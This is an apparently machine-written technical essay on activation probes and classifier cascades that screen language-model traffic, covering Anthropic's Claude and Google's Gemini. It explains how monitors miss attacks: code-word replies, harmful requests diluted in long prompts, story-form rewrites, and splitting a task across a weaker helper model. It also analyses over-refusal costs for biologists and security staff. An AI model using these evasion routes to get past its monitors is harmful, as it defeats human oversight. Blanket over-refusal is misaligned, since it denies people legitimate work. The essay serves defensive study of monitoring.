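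Showing that a harm is rare takes a very large log. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one harmful, in a system with 100 combinations of situation and action. By Baheri and Wei's formula, at 95% confidence, the chance of harm could still be as high as 6.4% per use after 1,000 harmless uses. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 4 million uses. Engineers don't need this much data if they know that an action can't cause the harm, but the guarantee fails if they overlook a possible outcome.

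Most of what people worry about in language models is harder to define than deleting a protected file. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list, at design time, all the ways an agent might fail. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, point out that the same reply can help one person and harm another, so a rule such as "do not escalate conflict" is hard to turn into a test. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for robots, since their laser-based rules can't express that a glass should not stand near the edge of a table.

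A runtime monitor needs a state it can observe. A shield can read the file path in a tool call directly, but a feature monitor reads activations, which come from the unverified model. ASTM's standard does not let a monitor rely on unverified data until another certified component has checked it, for example by rejecting a compass reading above 360 degrees. No comparable check confirms that a "deception" feature is active whenever the model deceives someone. Zheng and colleagues prefer monitors that read explicit descriptions of objects and events, and note that some verified properties depend on hidden states or future behaviour that no monitor can observe.

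Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved a limit on what a monitor can do when a safe situation and a dangerous one look alike:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the risk of permitting something harmful, β is the risk of failing to permit something useful, and δ measures how different the two situations look to the monitor, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. Suppose a researcher and an attacker send the same question about a virus, and the monitor has no other information about them. Then δ is 0, and a monitor that lets the researcher through 90% of the time must let the attacker through at least 90% of the time. Reading activations doesn't help, because the model computes them from the same text. It may help when the danger comes from the model, whose activations can contain information that its output leaves out.

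A model can also try again after a monitor blocks it, so misses add up over attempts, just as false alarms do. If errors are independent, a monitor that wrongly accepts 5% of bad actions will let through at least one of 50 bad actions 92% of the time. Wan and colleagues show that a guarantee for every possible model requires all permitted actions to be safe at once, so that the model has no bad option to find. Baheri and Wei's shield works this way because it fixes the permitted actions before the model proposes one, unlike a probe that scores each attempt separately.

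**A safe fallback.** A chatbot can refuse and an agent can stop, which is simpler than landing an aircraft but can still do harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable, although Baheri and Wei assume that halting is always safe. Refusal can harm someone in distress, since Ramnauth and colleagues note that a reply that seems dismissive can make anxiety worse. They also report that current systems typically lack verified fallbacks and formal rules for when to switch to them.

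**Time to switch.** Software can usually hold back a language model's tool call or reply until a check has finished, whereas an aircraft keeps moving while its monitor calculates. It is harder to tell early enough that a sequence of harmless-looking steps will end badly. A ground-collision system can use physics to project the aircraft's path, but no similarly reliable model predicts where a conversation will lead. Ramnauth and colleagues observe that many safeguards for language models judge each step separately, so they may detect a problem only once the system is committed to it. Baheri and Wei's method looks several steps ahead, but it can predict only the dangers that engineers have described in its yes-or-no facts.

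## Anthropic's probe on all Claude traffic and the cost of false alarms

Anthropic has no proof that Claude is safe in any region of its inputs, so its monitor has to screen every conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear probe reads Claude's activations during each exchange and a separate language model checks the exchanges that look suspicious. The monitor is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its safety training would normally prevent. The paper covers answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

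The first version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's prompts and another for Claude's replies. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased computation by 23.7%. Attackers also exploited the separation between the two classifiers. For example, a reply written in code words can look harmless to a classifier that has not read the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation than the pair it replaced, and they turned to probes mainly to reduce that computation.

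### How the probe scores a conversation

The probe has to give a verdict while Claude is still writing, so that the system can stop a harmful reply before the user has all of it. At each token t it computes

zₜ = w·ψₜ + b

Here ψₜ is the activations of every layer at that token, joined into one long list, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A score above zero means that the probe rates harm as more likely than not. The scores are then averaged over 16 tokens:

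z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Without this smoothing, a single odd token could block a harmless reply. If 15 tokens score −3 and one scores 20, the average is about −1.6, still on the harmless side. Much shorter and much longer windows did worse in tests. In deployment, Anthropic replaces the window with a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

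The training labels were a harder problem. Each conversation has a single label, harmful or harmless, but most of a conversation labelled harmful may be harmless. If two conversations open with the same chemistry question and only one goes on to ask about a weapon, an ordinary loss function would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. That would be a serious fault in a monitor that checks every token, since one flag is enough to end the reply.

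Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting each position by the probe's own score:

loss = the sum of uₜℓₜ over all positions, where uₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / (the sum of exp(z̄) over all positions)

The term ℓₜ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction at token t. The weights uₜ are a softmax, a standard way to turn scores into shares that add up to one. (The general formula divides each score by a constant, which they set to 1.)

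Take a conversation with only three positions, where the smoothed scores are −4, −4 and 3. The last position gets 99.8% of the weight, with these results:

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.7 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.0 | 3.0 |

If the conversation is harmful, low scores at the start add almost nothing to the loss, so the probe can score the opening as harmless until harm appears. If the conversation is harmless, the false alarm at the end accounts for most of the loss. This matches how the monitor is used, since one confident mistake blocks everything that follows. Smoothing and softmax weighting each made the probe better at stopping jailbreaks, and combining them worked best.

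### Which layers to read

To find out how many layers a probe needs to read, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 saved exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons-related answers out of a model. They set every probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use. When the probe read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers did consistently worse.

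The experiment does not show why. One plausible reason is that layers represent different things, so a signal that is clear in one layer may be faint in another. Whatever the reason, a developer who reads every layer does not have to guess which ones will contain evidence of harm.

Reading every layer also adds very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. But a probe works only on the model whose activations it reads, so each new Claude model needs a new probe.

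The 1.4% figure probably makes the probe look better than it is. An attack counted as blocked if the probe raised a flag at any point in the reply, even if the user would already have read the harmful part. Some of those flags may have been late by Pramod and colleagues' definition. The test also used existing attacks, so nobody could adapt them to the probe. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests by itself.

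### How a cascade turns refusals into computation

In the final system, a high probe score sends the exchange to a classifier that Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The system then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score)

Suppose the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3. The combined score is −0.25, so with a cut-off at zero the reply continues, although the probe alone would have stopped it. If the classifier gave −1 instead, the combined score would be 0.65 and the reply would stop.

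The probe's score still counts in the final decision because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On the saved attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with the Haiku classifier blocked more attacks than either alone. But if an attacker can keep the probe's score low enough, the classifier never runs.

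Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It was a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with three earlier designs:

| System | Relative computation | Refusals per million | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
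|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 730 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 380 | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 360 | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 500 | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. The last step cut computation from 27.8 to 3.5, mostly by replacing the small language model that had screened all traffic in the earlier cascade. That model took 77% of the cascade's computation, so removing it leaves about 6.4. Escalating 5.5% of exchanges instead of about 10% reduces this to 3.5.

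The improvement in refusals is less clear. The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own implementation of the older design. The paper's headline comparison is with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper, which gives a drop of 87%. Both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. These figures come from different periods and may reflect different traffic, but they are no evidence that the probe reduced refusals. The probe's clear benefit is that screening takes much less computation.

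### What the remaining refusals cost

At these rates, a million exchanges produce 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. Suppose 10 of the million are harmful. Even if the system refuses all 10, it also refuses 490 harmless exchanges, so only 2% of its refusals are correct. At least 250 exchanges in a million would have to be harmful for half of the refusals to be correct. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the refusals were correct.

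If the probe refused every exchange it now escalates, it would refuse 55,000 per million, 110 times as many as the cascade does. The cascade runs the Haiku classifier on these exchanges and clears 54,500 of them, so most of the probe's false alarms require extra computation, but users never notice them. Anthropic compares this to escalating a request to a manager instead of declining it.

The other 490 exchanges are wrongly refused, and these refusals probably affect a small group of users. If 1% of exchanges concerned chemistry or biology and all the wrongful refusals were among them, 4.9% of exchanges on those subjects would be wrongly refused. A chemistry teacher could be refused every week while most people never were.

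### Deliberate false alarms in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic limited to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers flagged requests instead.

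At launch, Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure can't be compared directly with Sonnet 4.5's rate of 0.05% of exchanges, because a session can contain many exchanges. If every session had 20 exchanges and the flags were spread evenly, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, roughly five times Sonnet 4.5's rate.

The arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture for aircraft, except that nobody has proved the fallback, Opus 4.8, safe; it is only less capable of causing harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes the same design as the 2026 paper, in which a probe monitors all traffic and a language model checks what the probe escalates. The classifiers fired consistently on tests of hacking ability, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion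 depends on the classifiers still firing when users try to avoid them.

Falling back to a weaker model also makes a lower threshold reasonable. If a false alarm costs C and a missed harm costs H, flagging a request is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above

C / (C + H)

If missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the monitor should flag any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If flagged requests get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, and that is only a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, the threshold should drop to about 0.01%. The monitor will then flag more harmless requests, which is acceptable because each false alarm matters less.

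Some individual flags at launch were hard to defend. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though it soon stopped doing so. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test, put 120 harmless exam questions to both models. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test had only 15 questions per subject, but the blocked questions were clearly concentrated in biology, chemistry and medicine.

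This was largely intentional. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could release it for other uses sooner. Flagging a question about giraffes and natural selection was therefore a false alarm if the aim was to detect danger, but not if the aim was to detect biology. A monitor's false-positive rate depends on which of these aims its developers measure it against.

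Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless and calls this band a "safety margin". *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the margin also protects against jailbreaks, because a prompt that only slightly defeats the classifier may unlock only something in the margin. The same post announced a retrained cybersecurity classifier that blocks more, so it flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In August, by contrast, Anthropic reported that retraining its biology classifier had reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, partly because it had rewritten the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses.

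By September, Anthropic expected Fable 5.1 to produce significantly fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model. The system card also reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless test requests through the API and 0.34% on Anthropic's website. Those tests ran without the production classifiers, so the rates include the model's own refusals but not the monitor's false alarms.

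### Who pays for a blocked request

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that a flagged conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. A file or search result that the user did not write can trigger a flag. For some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for a blocked request even if Claude had not yet produced any output. Anthropic says that this charge disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories. Developers who use Claude through the API get a blocked response unless they have set up a fallback.

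The safeguards cause problems for other people too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Biologists who work on viruses, toxins or drug design still can't rely on the model for professional research. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to help detect attacks, which reduces privacy even for customers who never trigger a flag.

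Better classifiers can remove only some of these problems, because of the limit Wan and colleagues proved for situations that look alike to a monitor. Anthropic's main answer is to find out more about who is asking. It gives vetted biologists and security professionals access with looser safeguards, and for its Opus 5 models it also considers signals of how trustworthy an account is.

### What a failed attack shows

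Red-teaming means paying people to attack a system before real attackers do. Anthropic offered red-teamers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a domain of harmful questions. Participants had eight target questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

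Participants made about 198,000 attempts against the cascade with the probe over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover and did not work on all eight questions. This is the lowest rate of the four systems, but it rests on a single vulnerability. If this system were as vulnerable as the cascade without a probe, and attempts succeeded independently, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest design's rate, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The results therefore don't establish that the probe made the system more robust.

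More attempts would narrow this uncertainty but would not turn the result into a certificate. If the 198,000 attempts were a random sample of future attacks, one success would imply, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 42,000 future attacks will work. But attackers don't choose at random, because they abandon what fails and build on what nearly works. Once someone finds a method that succeeds, they can reuse it and share it, and its success rate may then be close to 100%.

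A failed search for jailbreaks can be misleading, as the cascade without a probe shows. Participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems.

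Red-teaming does provide evidence of how much work an attack takes. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Thirty hours of skilled work is an obstacle for most people, but much less of one for a government or a well-funded criminal group. That figure also depends on the tools available at the time, and an attacker with better automated tools could try far more variations for the same money.

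Evading a monitor can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises that had worked against the older classifiers. One reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and the other reduced it to 49%. The gap between the two suggests that a persistent attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Attackers may not need to defeat the classifier. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. Attackers can also spread a harmful task over several requests. Trajectory Labs, a company that tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to produce working exploits for known software flaws. According to the system card, it never got one from Fable 5.1 alone. It succeeded in four sessions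 with the help of a second, weaker model, after asking Fable 5.1 only for things that Anthropic's policy permits. A lower threshold might have stopped those sessions, but only by blocking the same requests from everyone else.

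## Google's probes for Gemini and changes in the inputs

Anthropic measured its refusal rate on one month of Claude traffic. That rate and the monitor's recall can both change if users send different inputs. Google DeepMind ran into this problem while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes that did well on short prompts missed nearly every attack in very long ones. Kramár and colleagues tested several fixes, and by January 2026 Google had used their findings to deploy probes in its Gemini products.

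Cyberattacks are a hard case for a monitor because harmful requests look much like useful ones. A question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked could come from a student, a security team or an attacker. The probes read one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas Anthropic's reads every layer, and they score only the user's prompt, not the reply. Kramár and colleagues trained them on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short. The test data differed from the training data on purpose, and included:

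- prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code, some with an attack request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code
- conversations that begin harmlessly and turn malicious over several turns, of which the training data had only 41
- attacks disguised with publicly known jailbreaks
- red-teaming prompts, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote an attack as part of a story and an automated grader checked that the model's answer was still harmful

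### From token scores to one score

A probe scores every token, then combines the scores into one number for the whole prompt, most simply by taking the mean. Suppose each token of a harmful passage scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. A prompt with 100 harmful tokens and 20 harmless ones averages (500 − 20)/120 = 4, so the probe flags it. If the same 100 tokens are in a million tokens of code, the average is −0.9994, so the probe misses them. With these scores, the probe flags a prompt only if the harmful passage makes up more than a sixth of it.

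An attention probe learns a second score, a, for how much each token matters, and uses it to weight the harm scores v:

s = (e^a₁ v₁ + … + e^aₙ vₙ) / (e^a₁ + … + e^aₙ)

This helps, but less as the prompt gets longer. If each harmful token gets 400 times the weight of an ordinary one, a 10,000-token prompt with the same passage scores about 3.8. In a million-token prompt, the passage gets less than 4% of the total weight, and the score falls to about −0.77.

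Taking the maximum avoids dilution, since the highest-scoring token still scores 5 however long the prompt is. Kramár and colleagues' version, MultiMax, computes several harm scores for each token, takes the maximum of each score over the prompt and adds these maxima. But every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a million-token prompt has about a 63% chance of setting off the monitor.

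A compromise is the maximum of rolling means, which averages the scores in every window of 10 tokens and takes the highest average. A window with one odd token that scores 8 and nine tokens that score −1 averages −0.1, while a window of ten harmful tokens still averages 5. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments works this way, but uses attention weights to average the scores in each window.

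### Results on long prompts and disguised attacks

The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each monitor flagged and the share of attacks that it missed.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed red-teaming prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
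| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, maximum in use | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Selected probe, rolling means | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 33.9% |

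The mean and attention probes have very low false-positive rates on long prompts, but only because they flag almost no long prompts. An operator who judged the monitor by its number of false alarms after users started sending longer prompts would have seen nothing wrong, and might have thought the monitor had improved.

Switching the attention probe to a maximum fixes the misses but raises the false-positive rate on long prompts to 44%. The selected probe avoids both problems. It missed half as many long attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash but raised nearly twice as many false alarms on long prompts. The probe did better on harmless security questions, which resemble attacks, flagging 6.7% of short ones while Flash flagged 14.1%. It also flagged 11.5% of harmless security conversations, compared with 19.7% for Flash, but every reported rate for these conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so the difference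 is probably 7 false alarms against 12.

The repair worked only for changes in input length. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the red-teaming prompts, almost the same share as the plain attention probe. It also missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, twice Flash's rate. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

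A developer could not have found the right design without testing on long prompts. The plain attention probe narrowly came first on a set of public classification tasks with similar training and test data, but the same design missed 88% of the long attacks.

The language models are still somewhat better overall. On Kramár and colleagues' weighted measure, Flash had an error of 2.04% and Pro 2.21%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. The paper says another probe outperforms all the language models, but that probe's error on the same measure was 2.50%. The probes do, however, need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

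### The price of a false alarm

Every rate in the table depends on a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its errors on a separate set of examples:

loss = (the sum of wᵢ × error rateᵢ) / (the sum of wᵢ)

The weight w is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. A lower threshold that adds 0.1 percentage points to the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the miss rate by more than 1 percentage point.

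Google gives the false-alarm rate ten times the weight of the miss rate, but because harmless prompts are far more common than attacks, this doesn't mean it cares ten times as much about each false alarm as about each missed attack. Suppose 100 prompts in a million are attacks. Then 0.1 percentage points of false alarms is about 1,000 prompts, and 1 percentage point of misses is a single attack, so the weights mean accepting up to 1,000 false alarms to catch one more attack. If only one prompt in a million were an attack, the same weights would mean accepting up to 100,000. A developer who sets weights on rates therefore needs to estimate the share of prompts that are attacks to know how many false alarms they are accepting per attack caught, and that share is usually the least certain number.

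The weight of 2 means that a given rate of false alarms among people who ask about security counts one twenty-fifth as much as the same rate among everyone else. Kramár and colleagues consider it acceptable to flag such questions occasionally. As with Anthropic's biology filters, the false alarms mainly affect people who work in the field.

An earlier version of the study gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which the researchers raised to 5 because they judged the misses too high. For the same kind of probe, the miss rate then fell from 16.7% to 8.6% on short attacks and from 70% to 42% on the red-teaming prompts, while false alarms on ordinary prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. Changing the weight affected the miss rate on the red-teaming prompts more than replacing the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash would have.

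According to the paper's list of datasets, the examples used to set the threshold included only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. The weight of 2 therefore affected the final scores but not the thresholds, which nobody had checked on long prompts before the test. Long prompts were left out deliberately, to imitate what happens when a monitor receives inputs that its developers did not plan for.

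### Longer training or a second opinion

After training on long prompts, the attention probe missed only 1.3% of the long attacks. But this training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, and engineers had to keep moving them in and out. The rolling-means probe did nearly as well after training only on short prompts.

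Google also used AlphaEvolve to search for probe designs automatically. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived by itself at one similar to MultiMax. Its final design flagged only 0.1% of ordinary prompts and missed 28% of the red-teaming prompts, far fewer than the selected probe. But it missed 32% of the multi-turn attacks and 11% of the known jailbreaks, of which the selected probe missed 2%. No design was best on every kind of input.

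A cascade offers some protection against shifts that the probe handles badly, because it passes some prompts to a large language model, which has seen a much wider range of text. Google's two-threshold cascade uses Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues report that the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone and used about a fiftieth of the computation. They give the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Sending more prompts increased the error, so the probe must have been right more often than Flash at very high and very low scores. However, the confidence intervals overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade roughly matches Flash with far less computation.

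### High-stakes conversations and local examples

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) studied a broader change than longer prompts, from artificial training data to mostly real conversations. Their probes are meant to detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which the text suggests that significant harm could result. They trained the probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations for about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets, including medical transcripts, mental health posts and attempts to misuse a chatbot in several languages.

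The best probes reached an average AUROC of about 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of positive cases, while the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

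They suggest using the probe as a first filter with a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, where recall is much higher. This would work, but it would lose much of the saving, because a probe that flags 30% of harmless conversations sends nearly a third of all traffic to the second stage, compared with 5.5% for Anthropic's probe.

The ranking of designs also differed from Google's. Here the attention probe and the mean did well, and the maximum of rolling means did worse. A request for malware can fit into ten tokens, but whether a medical conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. The best way to combine token scores therefore depends on the target, and a developer who copied Google's design for another purpose could get a worse monitor.

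Some of the errors show what the probe had learned. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering" could get past it. A request for advice on harassing strangers scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

In a post about the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that further training on 32 labelled examples from the target setting raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. Using 256 examples raised it above 0.97, higher than that of any language model they had prompted. Starting from the artificial data still helped with 256 local examples. However, AUROC can be high even when recall at a strict threshold is poor, as with one of Gao's monitors.

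Half of the local examples were high-stakes. That balance is easy to get with medical conversations but hard to get with attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, reviewers would have to read about 160,000 randomly chosen prompts to find the 16 attacks needed for a balanced set of 32.

Harmless examples are much easier to collect than harmful ones, and adding more of them can improve a probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam emails from between 1 and 10 examples of spam. Adding 1,750 ordinary emails raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by about 9 percentage points on average for the best probes, compared with training on equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails. On spam text messages, which the probes had never seen, the same change lowered recall by about 3 points.

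Artificial examples can help a little when real ones are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write as many new spam emails as they had real ones, and this improved the probes about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many artificial emails as real ones made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the model's writing style.

### Other tests from 2026

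David and Fomin (2026) report the most encouraging results in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They used 13 collections of jailbreaks, injected instructions and ordinary chat, and tested probes on each collection after leaving it out of training. This test is demanding, since similar classifiers in earlier work by Fomin, which they cite, lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) on left-out collections.

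Their remedy is to add a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction, and the system then removes the instruction so that the model's answer to the user does not change. This improved AUROC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC rose from 80 to 90 on one dataset and from 81 to 91 on another. The average gain was at most about 4 points, and a Qwen model whose probe already scored close to the maximum hardly benefited.

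Asking the model to sort the input into classes "A" and "B", with no explanation of either, improved the ranking about as much. David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, therefore don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself. The instruction also helped in 110 of 120 comparisons using probes that combine many tokens in the ways Google tested.

Gao's results on other data are mixed. On the high-stakes data from McKenzie and colleagues, a monitor that combined activations with the words of the text reached an AUROC of 0.957. With a threshold meant to allow at most 5% false alarms, it caught 64% of the high-stakes cases. It raised false alarms on only 0.7% of harmless cases, because Gao had just 69 harmless cases for setting the threshold and so had to set it cautiously. With more data, a lower threshold might have caught more high-stakes cases. A second monitor, which predicts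 whether a model will refuse a request, caught 71% of refusals among requests absent from the training data, close to the 72% it caught in the full test.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) shows a more basic difficulty. It tests probes on 70 pairs of requests, each containing a harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic. A probe can score a harmful request above its partner but below harmless requests on other topics. Suppose the harmful and harmless questions about explosives score 3 and 2, and those about passwords score 1 and 0. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful password question also blocks the harmless explosives question. A monitor applies one threshold to all topics, so ranking requests well within each topic isn't enough. If traffic shifts towards topics with high scores, false alarms rise even though the probe is no worse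 at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The developer can also cause a shift by updating the monitored model, which changes the activations even if users keep sending the same prompts. A threshold that suited the old version may not suit the new one. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) is about probes that stay unchanged through such an update.

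### What a monitor's claim covers after a shift

Results like Google's support a separate claim about recall for each kind of input tested, rather than one overall figure. For long prompts, the selected probe flagged 97% of attacks and 1.2% of harmless prompts. The test put one request in one of three places in a body of code, so the result does not cover an attacker who spreads a request over twenty files or hides it in a long legal contract.

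Averages are reasonable for false alarms, since ordinary users have no reason to seek them out, but misleading for missed attacks, since attackers can choose which kind of attack to use. If attacks were spread evenly over the five kinds in Google's test, the selected probe would catch about 83% of them, but it would catch only 58% if attackers switched to writing stories. It could catch even fewer as attackers got better at writing them. When Kramár and colleagues had AlphaEvolve refine the instructions for writing these stories, the share that succeeded rose from 20% to 26%.

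Every new kind of input therefore needs a new check, with enough data to support it. Gao's formula requires 59 independent harmless cases to support a 5% limit on false alarms with 95% confidence, and 2,995 to support a 0.1% limit. In one test with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent cases, too few even for a 10% limit, and so set no threshold.

A large company can quickly collect 2,995 harmless prompts from its own traffic, but it has to verify that they are harmless. Checking recall is harder. To show with the same confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of a new kind of attack, the developer needs 59 independent examples, and the monitor has to flag every one. If no one has used the attack yet, the developer's staff have to write the examples, and the result applies only to the attacks they thought of.

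## Sparse features as monitors compared with simpler probes

For a new attack, there may be no labelled examples on which to train a probe. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so a monitor built on its features might need fewer labelled examples or work better on unfamiliar inputs. The features might also help people understand why the monitor raised an alarm. Researchers have tested the first two possibilities by comparing feature-based monitors with probes trained on raw activations on the same task, and the probes have usually performed better.

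### From features to an alarm

The simplest feature monitor puts a threshold on one named feature. If feature 4,021 responds to instructions for making explosives, the monitor raises a flag whenever z₄₀₂₁ > τ. This takes no further training once someone has found the feature, but the monitor misses any such instructions that don't push the feature above τ.

A classifier over several features is less fragile than a monitor that relies on one. It is a linear probe that takes feature values as input instead of raw activations. Engineers usually pick the features whose average values differ most between harmful and harmless examples. A logical rule instead treats each feature as on or off and raises a flag for specified combinations, such as "pathogen AND aerosol".

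The autoencoder computes its features z from the activations x, so z can't contain any information about harm that x lacks, and it usually contains less. Features can help only by making the right pattern easier to learn. A probe that reads 4,000 activations has 4,000 weights, and with a few hundred training examples it may fit accidents of the data. A classifier limited to 16 features is less likely to do this because it has only 16 weights.

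### Tests against plain probes

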